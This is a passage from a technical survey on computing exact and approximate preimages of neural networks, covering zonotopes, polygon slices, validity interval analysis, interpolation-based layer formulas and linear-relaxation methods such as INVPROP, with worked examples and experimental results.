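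A zonotope is a set of the form $\{c + G\xi : -1 \le \xi_i \le 1\}$, the image of a cube under an affine map. To push it through an affine layer, we multiply $c$ and $G$ by the weights and add the constants to $c$. But every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, and cutting one usually destroys the symmetry. For example, cutting the square $-1 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1$ with the condition $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ leaves a triangle, so a program that stores only zonotopes has to enclose the triangle in a larger zonotope. Zonotopes are also bounded, so they can't represent most exact preimages unless the analyst restricts the domain.

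Hybrid zonotopes remove the symmetry by adding linear equations on $\xi$, and allow unions by letting some variables take only the values $-1$ and $1$. Take

$$\{2\beta + \xi : \beta \in \{-1, 1\},\ -1 \le \xi \le 1\}.$$

This is the union of the intervals $[-3, -1]$ and $[1, 3]$. With one such pair of variables for each of 50 coordinates, 100 variables describe $2^{50}$ separate boxes. The 2026 work on recurrent networks in the previous section uses this method to keep its exact sets compact.

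Using the set brings back the exponential growth, this time in computation. Checking whether a hybrid zonotope is empty means searching over its two-valued variables, the same kind of search a whole-network verifier does over ReLUs.

The network's weights and the output condition together describe any preimage exactly and compactly. An ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 parameters, and running it once shows whether a given input belongs to the set. Dathathri and colleagues' warning that high-dimensional shapes may have no description of polynomial size therefore applies to explicit lists. But the weights and output condition don't provide an easy way to tell whether the set is empty or overlaps another set. A more compact format saves memory, but it doesn't necessarily make such questions easier to answer.

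| Format | Cheap | Expensive | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | Intersections, cuts, going back through an affine layer | Emptiness tests, redundancy, projection | The list fills with empty pieces and redundant conditions, or rounding errors build up |
| Vertices | Emptiness tests, affine images | Intersections, cuts above two dimensions | The number of vertices explodes, and unbounded sets need separate directions |
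| Vertices and facets with incidences | Cuts | Memory | Memory runs out after a few more dimensions |
| Zonotope | Affine images, sums of sets | Exact cuts and unions | The stored set is larger than the true one |
| Hybrid zonotope | Affine images, intersections, unions | Emptiness and membership tests | The set fits in memory but the solver times out |
| Two-dimensional slice | Exact pieces, even with thousands of inputs | Anything outside the slice | The picture looks fine but a nearby input behaves badly |

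### Two-dimensional slices

A slice avoids most of these problems because polygons are simple to represent. A list of a polygon's vertices in counter-clockwise order also gives its edges, since each edge joins two neighbours in the list. Sotoudeh and Thakur used this representation to compute the weakest precondition restricted to a slice $X$, the set $\{x \in X : f(x) \in Y\}$.

The method works forwards from one polygon, computing each neuron's input at the vertices. If the signs differ, the line where the neuron switches cuts the polygon in two, and the program finds the new vertices by interpolating along the edges that cross the line. In the small network, for example, the input to $q$ is $-1$, $0$, $2.25$ and $1.25$ at the corners $(1, -2)$, $(2, -2)$, $(2, 0.25)$ and $(1, 0.25)$ of a box. The switching line passes through $(2, -2)$ and crosses the left edge at $(1, -1)$, dividing the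 box into a triangle where $q$ is off and a quadrilateral where it is on.

After the last layer, the network computes a single affine function on each polygon, so finding the part that maps into $Y$ takes only a few more cuts. The result is exact apart from rounding, and can be non-convex. The polygons need no more vertices in a space with thousands of dimensions, whereas describing them with inequalities would lead to linear programs with thousands of variables. The number of polygons can still grow exponentially in the worst case, but it didn't in the networks Sotoudeh and colleagues tested.

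For ACAS Xu, they compared these maps with DeepPoly, a tool that computes guaranteed linear bounds on a network's outputs. DeepPoly could not determine the advisory anywhere when applied to the whole slice. Dividing the slice into 625 parts took about 26 seconds and still left most of the interesting area undecided. Using 10,000 parts took around seven minutes and gave a usable but imprecise map. The exact map showed an area behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left could lead to the advice "weak left", a turn towards the intruder.

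Each of these maps fixes three of the five inputs: the intruder's heading and the two speeds. Taking 40 values for each fixed input would give 64,000 slices, which would take less than two hours to compute at 0.1 seconds each. An error at a heading between two of the chosen values could still go unnoticed. For a CIFAR-10 image, a slice fixes 3,070 dimensions, so such a sweep is impossible.

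## Approximating the set at each layer with simple formulas or intervals

A slice is exact but covers only two dimensions. An analyst can cover all of them by approximating the set at each layer with a simple one. Interval methods store a lowest and a highest value for each neuron, so 100 numbers describe a layer of 50 neurons. Interpolation methods store a short formula, usually a few linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Either kind of set can be larger than the true one, and the excess at one layer carries over to the next.

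### Passing ranges forwards and backwards

We can ask again whether class 2 ever wins outright in the box from the exact calculation on the small network, $0.5 \le x_1 \le 1$, $-0.5 \le x_2 \le 0.3$. Forward interval arithmetic gives $0.2 \le p \le 1.5$ and $0 \le q \le 1.3$. Class 2 can win only if $v_2$ is on, which requires $-0.5p + 0.1q > 0$. Within these ranges, $p = 0.2$ and $q = 1.3$ give $0.03$, so forward interval arithmetic alone cannot rule out a win for class 2.

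Now we assume that class 2 wins somewhere on the box and work backwards. The condition on $v_2$ is $q > 5p$. Since $p$ is at least $0.2$, $q$ must be above $1$, and since $q$ is at most $1.3$, $p$ must be below $0.26$. Both neurons are then on, so $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ and $x_1 - x_2 < 0.26$. With $x_2 \le 0.3$, the first inequality gives $x_1 > 0.7$ and the second gives $x_1 < 0.56$. No input satisfies both, so class 2 never wins on the box.

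Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1994), named this kind of reasoning validity interval analysis. His networks used the sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It always increases, so a range for a neuron's output converts directly into a range for the weighted sum that enters the neuron. Consider one layer of weights $w_{ik}$ and constants $\theta_i$ that connects neurons $k$ to neurons $i$. The ranges then become linear constraints on the activations $x_k$:

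$$a_k \le x_k \le b_k, \qquad a'_i \le \sum_k w_{ik} x_k + \theta_i \le b'_i.$$

In the forward phase, a linear programming solver finds the smallest and largest weighted sum for each neuron $i$ under these constraints. In the backward phase, it finds the smallest and largest value of each $x_k$. A new bound replaces the old one only if it is tighter. The method repeats both phases for every layer of weights until the ranges stop shrinking.

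To prove that the network assigns class $C$ to every input in a box, one adds the condition that the output is not $C$ and runs the analysis. If a range becomes empty, no input in the box meets that condition, so the claim holds. If the ranges stop changing and none is empty, the result is inconclusive, because the box may contain a counterexample or the ranges may be too loose to rule one out.

### The XOR network

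Thrun's examples included a network trained on XOR, as Zilke notes in a master's thesis on rule extraction. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Forets and Schilling reran the experiment in 2023 with the same weights, given here to three decimals:

$$h_1 = \sigma(-4.602x_1 + 4.743x_2 + 2.741), \qquad h_2 = \sigma(-3.194x_1 + 2.900x_2 - 1.497)$$

$$y = \sigma(-4.572h_1 + 4.649h_2 + 2.102)$$

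Both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The output is 0.21 at $(0, 0)$, 0.78 at $(0, 1)$, 0.82 at $(1, 0)$ and 0.17 at $(1, 1)$.

Suppose $x_1$ is between 0.8 and 1 and the output is at least 0.5. Then $x_2$ ought to be small. With $x_2$ still anywhere in $[0, 1]$, the forward pass gives $h_1 \ge 0.135$ and $h_2 \le 0.240$, so the output is at most 0.931. Going backwards, an output of at least 0.5 means that the last weighted sum is at least 0, which gives

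$$h_1 \le \frac{4.649 \times 0.240 + 2.102}{4.572} = 0.704.$$

Inverting the sigmoid gives an upper bound of $0.866$ on the weighted sum for $h_1$. Under this bound, $x_2$ is largest when $x_1 = 1$, so $x_2 \le (0.866 - 2.741 + 4.602)/4.743 = 0.575$. The next forward pass starts from this smaller range for $x_2$.

| Round | Upper bound on $h_2$ | Upper bound on $y$ | Upper bound on $h_1$ | Upper bound on $x_2$ |
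|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.931 | 0.704 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.867 | 0.546 | 0.431 |
| 3 | 0.057 | 0.852 | 0.518 | 0.408 |
| 4 | 0.054 | 0.850 | 0.514 | 0.404 |

Each round removes roughly 85% of the remaining distance to the limit, so further rounds change almost nothing. This fits what Maire (2000) showed in *On the convergence of validity interval analysis*: the ranges converge in one run for a network with a single layer of weights, and at an exponential rate on average for deeper networks.

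Forets and Schilling report matching bounds, $x_2 \le 0.41$ and an output of at most 0.86, compared with 0.94 from a forward pass alone. They seem to have misprinted the range of $x_1$. Their paper has $[0, 2]$, which extends beyond the input domain. Their slides have $[0, 0.2]$, which can't be right for this run either, because the input $(0, 1)$ gives 0.78 and violates $x_2 \le 0.41$. The range $[0.8, 1]$ reproduces their figures. The range $[0, 0.2]$ fits two of their other runs. In one, $x_2$ is in $[0.8, 1]$ and the output lies between 0.51 and 0.79. In the other, $x_2$ is also in $[0, 0.2]$ and the output must be at least 0.5. The ranges then become empty, which proves that this combination is impossible.

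Plain intervals gave an upper limit of 0.404 on $x_2$ in the run above, but the exact limit is about 0.382. They overshoot because they bound $h_2$ using $x_1 = 0.8$ and then bound $x_2$ using $x_1 = 1$, though a single input has only one value of $x_1$. Thrun's linear programs apply the conditions on $h_1$ and $h_2$ together when they bound the inputs, and would give a limit of about 0.384. The small remaining gap comes from handling the two layers of weights separately. Thrun acknowledged that this makes the method overly conservative and can prevent it from confirming correct rules.

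Splitting the ranges into smaller parts also helps. If we restart the interval version with $x_2$ between 0.39 and 0.41, the first backward pass raises the lower bound on $x_1$ to about 0.985. The next forward pass gives an output below 0.5, which is a contradiction, so the upper bound on $x_2$ drops to 0.39.

### Covering a preimage with boxes

A proved rule of the form "if the input lies in this box, the class is $C$" identifies a box inside the preimage of $C$, so a list of such rules under-approximates the preimage by a union of boxes. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a rule more generally as a statement $\varphi(x) \Rightarrow \psi(N(x))$ about a network $N$, where $\varphi$ restricts only the input and $\psi$ only the output. Ideally, the rules would all be correct and would together cover every input.

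Thrun tried to find rules that covered the joint configurations of a robot arm mounted on a table. Some configurations would drive the arm into the table. A network with five hidden neurons had learned to predict the position of the arm's tip. The program picked a random configuration that no rule covered yet, then enlarged a box around it in small steps as long as the analysis could prove that the box was entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

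| Rules | Configurations covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Some rules were very general. One required only that the second joint angle be at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°, and it covered 17.1% of all configurations. Near the boundary between safe and unsafe, the boxes became tiny, because a box can't match a slanted or curved surface. Although the network had only a handful of neurons, ten thousand boxes left almost a sixth of the space undecided.

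The forward half of Thrun's method is now standard. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) describes forward interval propagation as the most commonly used method for certifying robustness. Propagating boxes backwards is harder, because the smallest box around an unbounded preimage is also unbounded.

In another experiment, Forets and Schilling avoided infinite boxes by using leaky ReLUs and layers of equal size. They gave the hidden layers of their earlier two-input network slopes of 0.01 and 0.02 for negative inputs, enclosed the image of the unit square in a box, and computed the preimage of that box in two ways. The exact method split the set into pieces at each activation step, while the approximate method replaced it with a single box. The approximation was about 100 times faster but visibly coarser. Inverting a leaky ReLU also magnifies any excess on the negative side.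 With a slope of 0.01, an output of $-0.1$ corresponds to an input of $-10$.

They also describe a simple way to under-approximate a preimage by following only one piece at each layer and dropping the others. If that piece has an empty preimage at an earlier layer, the program goes back and tries another. Every input it finds leads to the target outputs, but these inputs may be a very small part of the preimage.

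Boxes can fail even when they don't have to be infinite in every direction. In the small network, class 1 wins or ties exactly when $q \le 5p$, and the smallest box around that set is the whole quadrant $p \ge 0$, $q \ge 0$. Storing the box instead of this single slanted inequality would discard everything we know about the class.

### Finding a simple formula for each layer

Dathathri and colleagues store formulas made of such inequalities. Recall that $P_i$ is the set of inputs to layer $i$ that lead to the chosen outputs $Y$, and let $O_i$ be the over-approximation stored in its place. Before starting, the analyst runs the network on some sample inputs and keeps those whose outputs are outside $Y$. The algorithm then sets $O_{k+1} = Y$ and repeats these steps from the last layer to the first:

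1. Write down the condition $A_i$ that the output of layer $i$ lies in $O_{i+1}$.
2. Collect the activations that enter layer $i$ when the network runs on the retained samples. Call this finite set $B_i$.
3. Find a simple formula $O_i$ that follows from $A_i$ and is false at every point of $B_i$.
4. Use $O_i$ as the target for the layer before.

The formula $O_i$ is an interpolant between $A_i$ and $B_i$. It contains only variables for the inputs to layer $i$, because $A_i$ and $B_i$ share no other variables. Craig's 1957 interpolation theorem guarantees that an interpolant exists whenever two formulas contradict each other, and $A_i$ and $B_i$ always do. If an activation $z$ in $B_i$ satisfied $A_i$, then $\ell_i(z)$ would lie in $O_{i+1}$. But $\ell_i(z)$ is the same sample's activation one layer later, which $O_{i+1}$ already excludes.

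For example, in the small network with class 2 as the target, $Y$ is the set where $y_2 > y_1$, and the exact hidden condition is $q > 5p$. Two samples that are not classified as class 2, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.25)$, produce the activations $(p, q) = (1, 1)$ and $(0.25, 0.75)$. The formula $q > 3p$ is a valid interpolant because it follows from $q > 5p$, since $p$ is never negative, and is false at both samples.

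If we add the corner $(0.5, 0.3)$ of the query box as a sample, the algorithm has to reject the formula $q > 3p$. The network outputs a tie at that corner, with $(p, q) = (0.2, 0.8)$. The formula is true there because $0.8 > 0.6$. The formula $q > 4p$ still qualifies.

The complement of each formula is an under-approximation of the set where class 1 wins or ties. Pulling it back exactly through the first layer gives these conditions for inputs with $x_1 + x_2 > 0$:

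| Condition on $p$ and $q$ | Condition on the inputs | Largest $x_2$ allowed at $x_1 = 0.5$ | Does it prove the box query? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q \le 5p$ (exact) | $x_2 \le \tfrac{2}{3}x_1$ | 0.333 | yes |
| $q \le 4p$ | $x_2 \le 0.6x_1$ | 0.3 | yes |
| $q \le 3p$ | $x_2 \le 0.5x_1$ | 0.25 | no |

The box reaches $x_2 = 0.3$ at $x_1 = 0.5$, so $q \le 4p$ is the strictest condition of this form that still proves the property. Class 2 actually wins over 101.3 degrees of input directions, while the set from the failed attempt, $q > 3p$, covers 108.4 degrees. The proof failed even though this set was only 7% too large, because the excess lay where the query was closest to the boundary.

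### What the samples do

The result is sound whatever the samples are. If $O_{i+1}$ contains $P_{i+1}$, then

$$P_i = \ell_i^{-1}(P_{i+1}) \subseteq \ell_i^{-1}(O_{i+1}) = A_i \subseteq O_i,$$

where $A_i$ stands for the set of points that satisfy the condition. The samples do not appear in this argument. If there were none at all, a formula that is true everywhere would be a valid interpolant, and the final over-approximation would be the whole input space. That is a correct answer, but a useless one.

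The samples only make the formulas tighter. Dathathri and colleagues prove that the final set excludes every retained sample, so the excess can't grow to include those points as it passes through the layers. The samples also make the formulas accurate at activations the network really produces, whereas an exact backward step treats all activations alike. But nothing limits the excess between the samples. Dathathri and colleagues hope that simple formulas will generalise to other points, much as a simple model may fit new data better than a complicated one.

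Approximating the set from samples is more plausible with few inputs. With two inputs, 150 samples cover a square fairly densely. With eight, the signs of the coordinates alone define 256 regions, so 150 samples leave at least 106 of them empty.

Running the same algorithm on the complement of $Y$ and negating the result gives an under-approximation. It always contains all the retained samples, which are now those whose outputs are in $Y$.

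The algorithm also computes forward bounds on the activations first, so each interpolant has to contain only the part of $A_i$ inside those bounds, which makes it faster to find and check. If the early layers change, the stored formulas remain correct as long as the new activations stay inside the old bounds. The formulas may be less tight for the new activations, because the samples came from the old layers.

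### How a solver searches for the formula

The search builds on a 2013 algorithm by Albarghouthi and McMillan that looks for simple interpolants. It starts with a few polytopes that satisfy $A_i$ and a few that satisfy $B_i$, and tries to separate them with a hyperplane found using Farkas' lemma. By this lemma, if a list of linear inequalities has no common solution, some non-negative multiples of them add up to a contradiction such as $0 \le -1$. When the inequalities describe two polytopes with no common point, the multiples used for one polytope's inequalities give the coefficients of a hyperplane between the two polytopes.

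If no single hyperplane separates all the polytopes, the algorithm divides them into groups and uses several hyperplanes, so the resulting formula can be a union of polytopes. A solver then checks whether the formula follows from $A_i$ and is false throughout $B_i$. If the solver finds a counterexample, the algorithm adds it to the collection and tries again.

Checking that the formula follows from $A_i$ takes the most time. General-purpose solvers are slow at it because $A_i$ includes a layer of ReLUs. Dathathri and colleagues therefore encode the layer and the negated formula as a small network with max pooling at the end, and give it to the branch-and-bound verifier from *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. They also group counterexamples with similar activation patterns.

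The modular method uses an ordinary verifier to answer yes-or-no questions about one layer at a time. Verifiers have improved a lot since then, so this check should now be much faster, but its worst-case running time is still exponential in the width of the layer.

### Experiments on small networks

The experiments date from 2019, and all the networks are small. The simplest one has two hidden layers of 10 ReLUs and predicts which quadrant of the square $[-1, 1]^2$ a point belongs to with 99.65% accuracy. For the third quadrant, 150 samples from outside gave an over-approximation of 5 polytopes, and 50 samples from inside gave an under-approximation of 2. The two approximations were close, and both showed that the network misclassified some points along the border between the third and fourth quadrants.

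Dathathri and colleagues then varied the size of this network, using two to four hidden layers with 5, 8, 12, 16 or 20 neurons each. The running time, plotted on a scale up to 3,000 seconds, grew almost linearly with the number of layers but exponentially with their width. A modular method should ideally scale near-linearly with depth, but the largest of these networks has only 80 hidden neurons, and its layers are less than half as wide as those of ACAS Xu.

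They also used the stored sets to check robustness. For a network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons, they took 50 points in the third quadrant and allowed each coordinate to change by up to 0.5. Comparing the altered points with the under- and over-approximations settled 49 of the 50 cases in a total of 1.4 seconds, excluding the time to compute the two sets.

Dathathri and colleagues take this as evidence that the approximations are accurate. But a change of 0.5 is very large on this domain. Even with a perfect classifier, it can move any point closer than 0.5 to the border across it, and three quarters of the quadrant is that close. Finding counterexamples in such cases doesn't require very precise sets.

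The cart-pole controller has four inputs: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. Its network has two hidden layers and scored the maximum of 200. Computing an over-approximation for each of the two actions took under 5 minutes, and each was a union of just two half-spaces. The under-approximations were the complements of these unions, so each was a single polytope. The inequalities for "left" also made physical sense. A negative pole angle favours a push to the left, while a cart left of centre favours a push to the right.

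Dathathri and colleagues replaced the network with a controller that pushes left whenever the state satisfies the formula for "left". This controller also scored 200. They take this to mean that the formula closely matches the exact preimage, but two controllers can disagree in many states and still both keep the pole up. The score is better evidence that two inequalities are enough to balance the pole.

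Their safety proof for the same controller does not depend on how close the match is. The property was that if all four state variables are at most 0.1 in absolute value, the angular velocity is at most 0.5 in absolute value one step later. They showed that a push to the left keeps the angular velocity within this bound for every such state in the over-approximation of "left", and did the same for "right". This covers the network's actual choice because every state belongs to the over-approximation of the action the network takes there. The solver dReal, which can handle the sines and cosines in the physics, took 0.124 seconds. When they lowered the limit to 0.3 and used the under-approximations, where the network is certain to take the action in question, dReal found a counterexample with an angular velocity of 0.31 in 0.037 seconds.

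The last experiment is a safety monitor for a simulated swimming robot with three links. The controller maps eight state variables to two joint torques. The monitor measures each variable with an error of up to 0.1, and has to raise an alarm if any state consistent with its reading could produce torques whose absolute values sum to at least 1.0. It checks those states against a stored over-approximation of the high-torque states, so it doesn't have to analyse the network while the robot is moving.

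Over 50 readings, the check took 0.14 seconds on average, and Dathathri and colleagues note that checking the polytopes in parallel would be faster. Within the domain, the monitor can't miss a dangerous state, because the over-approximation contains them all. It can raise false alarms, though, and the researchers don't report how often it did. Without that number it is hard to tell how useful the monitor is, since one that raised the alarm at every reading would also never miss a dangerous state.

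### How the excess builds up

When each layer's set is approximated separately, the errors from all the layers add to the final excess. Suppose a network has three layers with one neuron each, all computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5z)$, and its output must be at most 1. Working backwards, the exact bounds on the layers' inputs are $z \le 2$, $z \le 4$ and $z \le 8$. If the approximation adds 0.1 to the bound at each layer, the last layer's bound becomes $2.1$. Pulling this back through the middle layer gives $4.2$, stored as $4.3$, and pulling that back through the first layer gives $8.6$, stored as $8.7$. The excess at the network's input is $0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7$, so the error made at the last layer contributes four times as much as the one made at the first. If each layer doubled its input instead of halving it, the last layer's error would shrink to a quarter of its size when pulled back to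 the network's input.

With many neurons, a layer can stretch the excess in some directions and shrink it in others. The first layer of the small network, however, rotates the plane by 45 degrees and scales all directions equally before the ReLUs, so loosening $q > 5p$ to $q > 3p$ adds the same angle, 7.1 degrees, to the hidden set and to the set of inputs.

Boxes have an additional source of error because they do not record which activations occur together. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small network that is robust on the input intervals $[-3, -1]$, $[-1, 1]$ and $[1, 3]$, but forward interval arithmetic returns the output range $[-1, 1]$ for all three. The true sets of activations remain separate after the second affine layer, but the boxes around them overlap. No later layer can undo this, because the boxes have lost the information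 that distinguished the sets.

An analyst can reduce the excess by splitting the input domain, adding samples near the relevant boundary, or approximating several layers together. In 1994, Thrun suggested the last of these, using nonlinear optimisation instead of linear programming, but warned that efficient methods of that kind might produce rules that do not describe the network accurately. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) introduced a method for over-approximating preimages that runs on graphics processors, needs no linear programming solver and can use branch and bound to tighten the result.

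## Bounding the preimage through all layers with linear relaxations

The preimage methods that now scale furthest all use linear relaxation. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, then combines the lines into two linear functions of the network's input, which bound the output from below and above. Each function gives a flat boundary in the input space. Unlike interval and interpolation methods, linear relaxation stores no sets between layers.

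### Two lines around a ReLU

Suppose a neuron's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$ on the region of interest. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU copies its input, and if $u \le 0$, it outputs zero. Neither case needs an approximation. In the remaining case, $l < 0 < u$, the neuron is unstable. The ReLU's graph is convex, so the line that joins its endpoints $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$ lies above it. Below it we can use any line through the origin with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, because $\alpha z \le z$ when $z$ is positive and $\alpha z \le 0$ when $z$ is negative:

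$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The range determines the upper line, but $\alpha$ is a free choice. According to *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), CROWN, the predecessor of α,β-CROWN, sets $\alpha = 1$ if $u \ge |l|$ and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise. The area between the two lines is $|l|(u-l)/2$ for $\alpha = 1$ and $u(u-l)/2$ for $\alpha = 0$, so this rule gives the smaller area. Later tools start from such a rule and adjust $\alpha$ by gradient steps.

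Two lines can bound smooth activation functions too, so these methods can handle networks that exact backward analysis can't. For functions such as Mish, *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) fits a piecewise-linear curve, extends it to curves above and below the function, and derives the two lines from those curves.

### From lines to half-spaces

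Take $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.5$ on $[-1, 1]$ with the target $f(x) \ge 0$. The true preimage is $[0.5, 1]$. Here $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so the upper line is $(x+1)/2$ and

$$\alpha x - 0.5 \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; 0.5x.$$

Any input with $f(x) \ge 0$ also satisfies $0.5x \ge 0$, so the upper bound gives a set that contains the preimage. Any input with $\alpha x - 0.5 \ge 0$ has $f(x) \ge 0$, so the lower bound gives a set inside the preimage.

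| Bound | Set it gives | Relation to $[0.5, 1]$ |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | $[0, 1]$ | contains it, at twice the length |
| Lower, $\alpha = 1$ | $[0.5, 1]$ | equal |
| Lower, $\alpha = 0.75$ | $[0.667, 1]$ | inside |
| Lower, $\alpha = 0.5$ | the single point 1 | inside |
| Lower, $\alpha = 0$ | empty | inside, but useless |

Splitting the interval at 0 makes both bounds exact. On $[-1, 0]$ the neuron is inactive and $f(x) = -0.5$, so no input qualifies. On $[0, 1]$ the neuron is active and $f(x) = x - 0.5$, so both bounds give $[0.5, 1]$.

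### Carrying the coefficients back through the layers

For a deeper network, we write one target inequality as $g(x) \ge 0$, where $g$ is a linear function of the outputs, and work backwards to bound $g$ from below. At an affine layer we substitute, as in the exact method. At a ReLU layer we replace each ReLU with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and with its upper line if its coefficient is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. For an upper bound on $g$ we swap the two lines. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) writes the step for the coefficients as

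$$A^{(i)} = A^{(i+1)} D^{(i)} W^{(i)},$$

where $D^{(i)}$ is a diagonal matrix of the chosen slopes. The constants accumulate separately. The exact backward step has the same form, but its diagonal contains only zeros and ones, and it keeps a separate piece for every activation pattern. With slopes in between, one inequality covers all the patterns.

We can try this on the small network from the earlier sections, with inputs in the unit square $0 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1$. The target is the set of outputs where class 2 wins outright, meaning $v_2 - v_1 > 0$. On this square, class 2 wins exactly when $x_2 > \tfrac{2}{3}x_1$, which covers two thirds of the area.

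We need a range for every ReLU input first. The input to $q$ is $x_1 + x_2$, which is never negative, so $q$ is stable. The input to $p$ is $x_1 - x_2$, which lies in $[-1, 1]$. For $s_1 = 0.5p - 0.2q$, interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 0.5 by pairing $p = 1$ with $q = 0$. The linear bound is tighter because it keeps both neurons in terms of the same inputs:

$$s_1 \le 0.25(x_1 - x_2 + 1) - 0.2(x_1 + x_2) = 0.05x_1 - 0.45x_2 + 0.25 \le 0.3.$$

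The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes this as a natural feature of propagating linear bounds backwards. Similar calculations give $-0.4 \le s_1 \le 0.3$ and $-0.4 \le s_2 \le 0.2$, which are the true ranges.

Now we bound $v_2 - v_1$ from below. The coefficient of $v_2$ is positive, so we use $v_2 \ge s_2$, with $\alpha = 1$. The coefficient of $v_1$ is negative, so we use its upper line, $v_1 \le \tfrac{3}{7}(s_1 + 0.4)$. Substituting gives

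$$v_2 - v_1 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{7}(-5p + 1.3q - 1.2) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{7}(-1.2x_1 + 3.8x_2 - 3.7),$$

where the second step uses $p \le (x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$, since the coefficient of $p$ is negative. The last expression is positive only in a tiny triangle at the corner $(0, 1)$, about 0.2% of the preimage.

The upper bound does better. With $\alpha = 1$ throughout, it is $\tfrac{1}{30}(-13x_1 + 27x_2 + 4)$, which is positive on 88% of the square. CROWN's rule would have chosen $\alpha = 0$ for $v_1$ and $v_2$, since their ranges extend further below zero than above it. The upper bound would then have excluded only one point of the square and the lower bound would have proved nothing, so the line with the smallest area is not always the best one for a preimage.

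### Using the target to tighten the ranges

These bounds are loose mainly because the ranges $l$ and $u$ cover the entire input region, which for a preimage is often the whole domain. Only the inputs that map into the target matter, so INVPROP, the algorithm from *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, uses the target to narrow the ranges.

In the example with $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.5$, by the upper line, all inputs with $f(x) \ge 0$ have $x \ge 0$, so we can raise $l$ from $-1$ to 0. The neuron is then stable, and a second pass gives the exact answer, $x \ge 0.5$, without splitting.

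In general, INVPROP looks for a lower limit on $c \cdot x$ over all inputs that reach the target, for some direction $c$. If the target is $Hf(x) + d \le 0$, it computes a lower bound on

$$\min_{x \in X}\; c \cdot x + \gamma \cdot (Hf(x) + d), \qquad \gamma \ge 0.$$

For inputs that reach the target, the added term is zero or negative, so the minimum can't exceed the smallest $c \cdot x$ among them. In the example, $c = 1$ and the target is $-f(x) \le 0$, so the expression is $x - \gamma f(x)$, which is at least $(1 - 0.5\gamma)x$. On $[-1, 1]$, the minimum of this lower bound is $-1$ with $\gamma = 0$, which is just the edge of the domain. It is $-0.5$ with $\gamma = 1$ and 0 with $\gamma = 2$. Gradient ascent optimizes $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ together. Every permitted value gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

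INVPROP applies the same formula to the hidden neurons. Their ranges then depend on later layers as well as earlier ones, so one sweep through the network is not enough. An example from the paper shows why. The network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1)$ for $x$ in $[-2, 2]$, and the output must lie between 1 and 1.02. The domain alone gives $[-2, 2]$ and the output condition alone gives $x \le 1.02$, but together they allow only $[0, 0.01]$. Solving the linear relaxation by hand, and starting each round from the ranges found in the last, gives:

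| Round | Lower limit on $x$ | Upper limit on $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $-2$ | 2 |
| 1 | $-1.2$ | 0.01 |
| 2 | $-0.0137$ | 0.01 |
| 3 | $-0.0041$ | 0.01 |
| 4 | $-0.0017$ | 0.01 |

If the program refines every layer, computation grows with the square of the network's depth, whereas it grows linearly in an ordinary pass.

### What INVPROP achieved

The best-known result concerns a double integrator, a simple control system with a position and a velocity. The task was to find all states from which the controller would drive the system into an obstacle within ten steps. The network for one step had layers of 12, 7 and 2 neurons, and INVPROP used half-spaces in 40 directions. In 17.9 seconds, it computed a set with 1.46 times the volume of the true preimage. The earlier method, ReBreach-LP, took 42.9 seconds and produced a set with 4,021 times the true volume.

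The claim that INVPROP is over 2,500 times tighter in certain settings comes from this result. The ratio owes as much to the baseline as to INVPROP, because ReBreach-LP's bounds weaken with every step back and the comparison spans ten steps. A second experiment used a quadrotor with six state variables. ReBreach-LP divided the problem into 15,625 parts and enclosed the preimage in a box of volume 0.064 after 662 seconds. INVPROP took 214 seconds to produce a box with a listed volume of 0.0000249. The paper's text gives the improvement as 257 times, but these volumes differ by a factor of about 2,570, so one of the figures probably has a misplaced decimal point.

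A set built from half-spaces is convex, which limits its accuracy when the preimage isn't. In one experiment, the preimage was the set of inputs that a two-input classifier treats as similar to its training data. An exact solver took 26 minutes to find the best position for each of the 40 half-spaces, and the resulting set was still 1.47 times the size of the preimage. INVPROP's set was 4.39 times the size of the preimage after 3.8 seconds. Dividing the domain into four parts and taking the union of the resulting sets lowered this to 1.14 times in 12 seconds, a closer fit than the exact solver's single convex set.

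INVPROP also helps with ordinary robustness queries, where the target is the set of wrong answers, but the gains are smaller. On 200 queries about four MNIST networks, α,β-CROWN proved 149 without it and 154 with it. On an object detector with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 input values, it raised the number of proofs from 48 to 54 out of 116 difficult queries. These runs tightened only the last two intermediate layers, and they returned yes-or-no answers, not preimages. For high-dimensional inputs, the paper recommends INVPROP mainly for enclosing preimages in boxes.

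### Splitting the region into disjoint polytopes

The other remedy for loose bounds is to split the region, as we did at 0 in the one-neuron example. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, build a preimage approximation around this idea, which can lie inside the preimage or contain it. If the target has several inequalities, their program bounds each one separately and intersects the half-spaces with the region to get a polytope. It then repeats three steps:

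1. Choose the region where the volume of the polytope differs most from that of the preimage, judging both from random samples.
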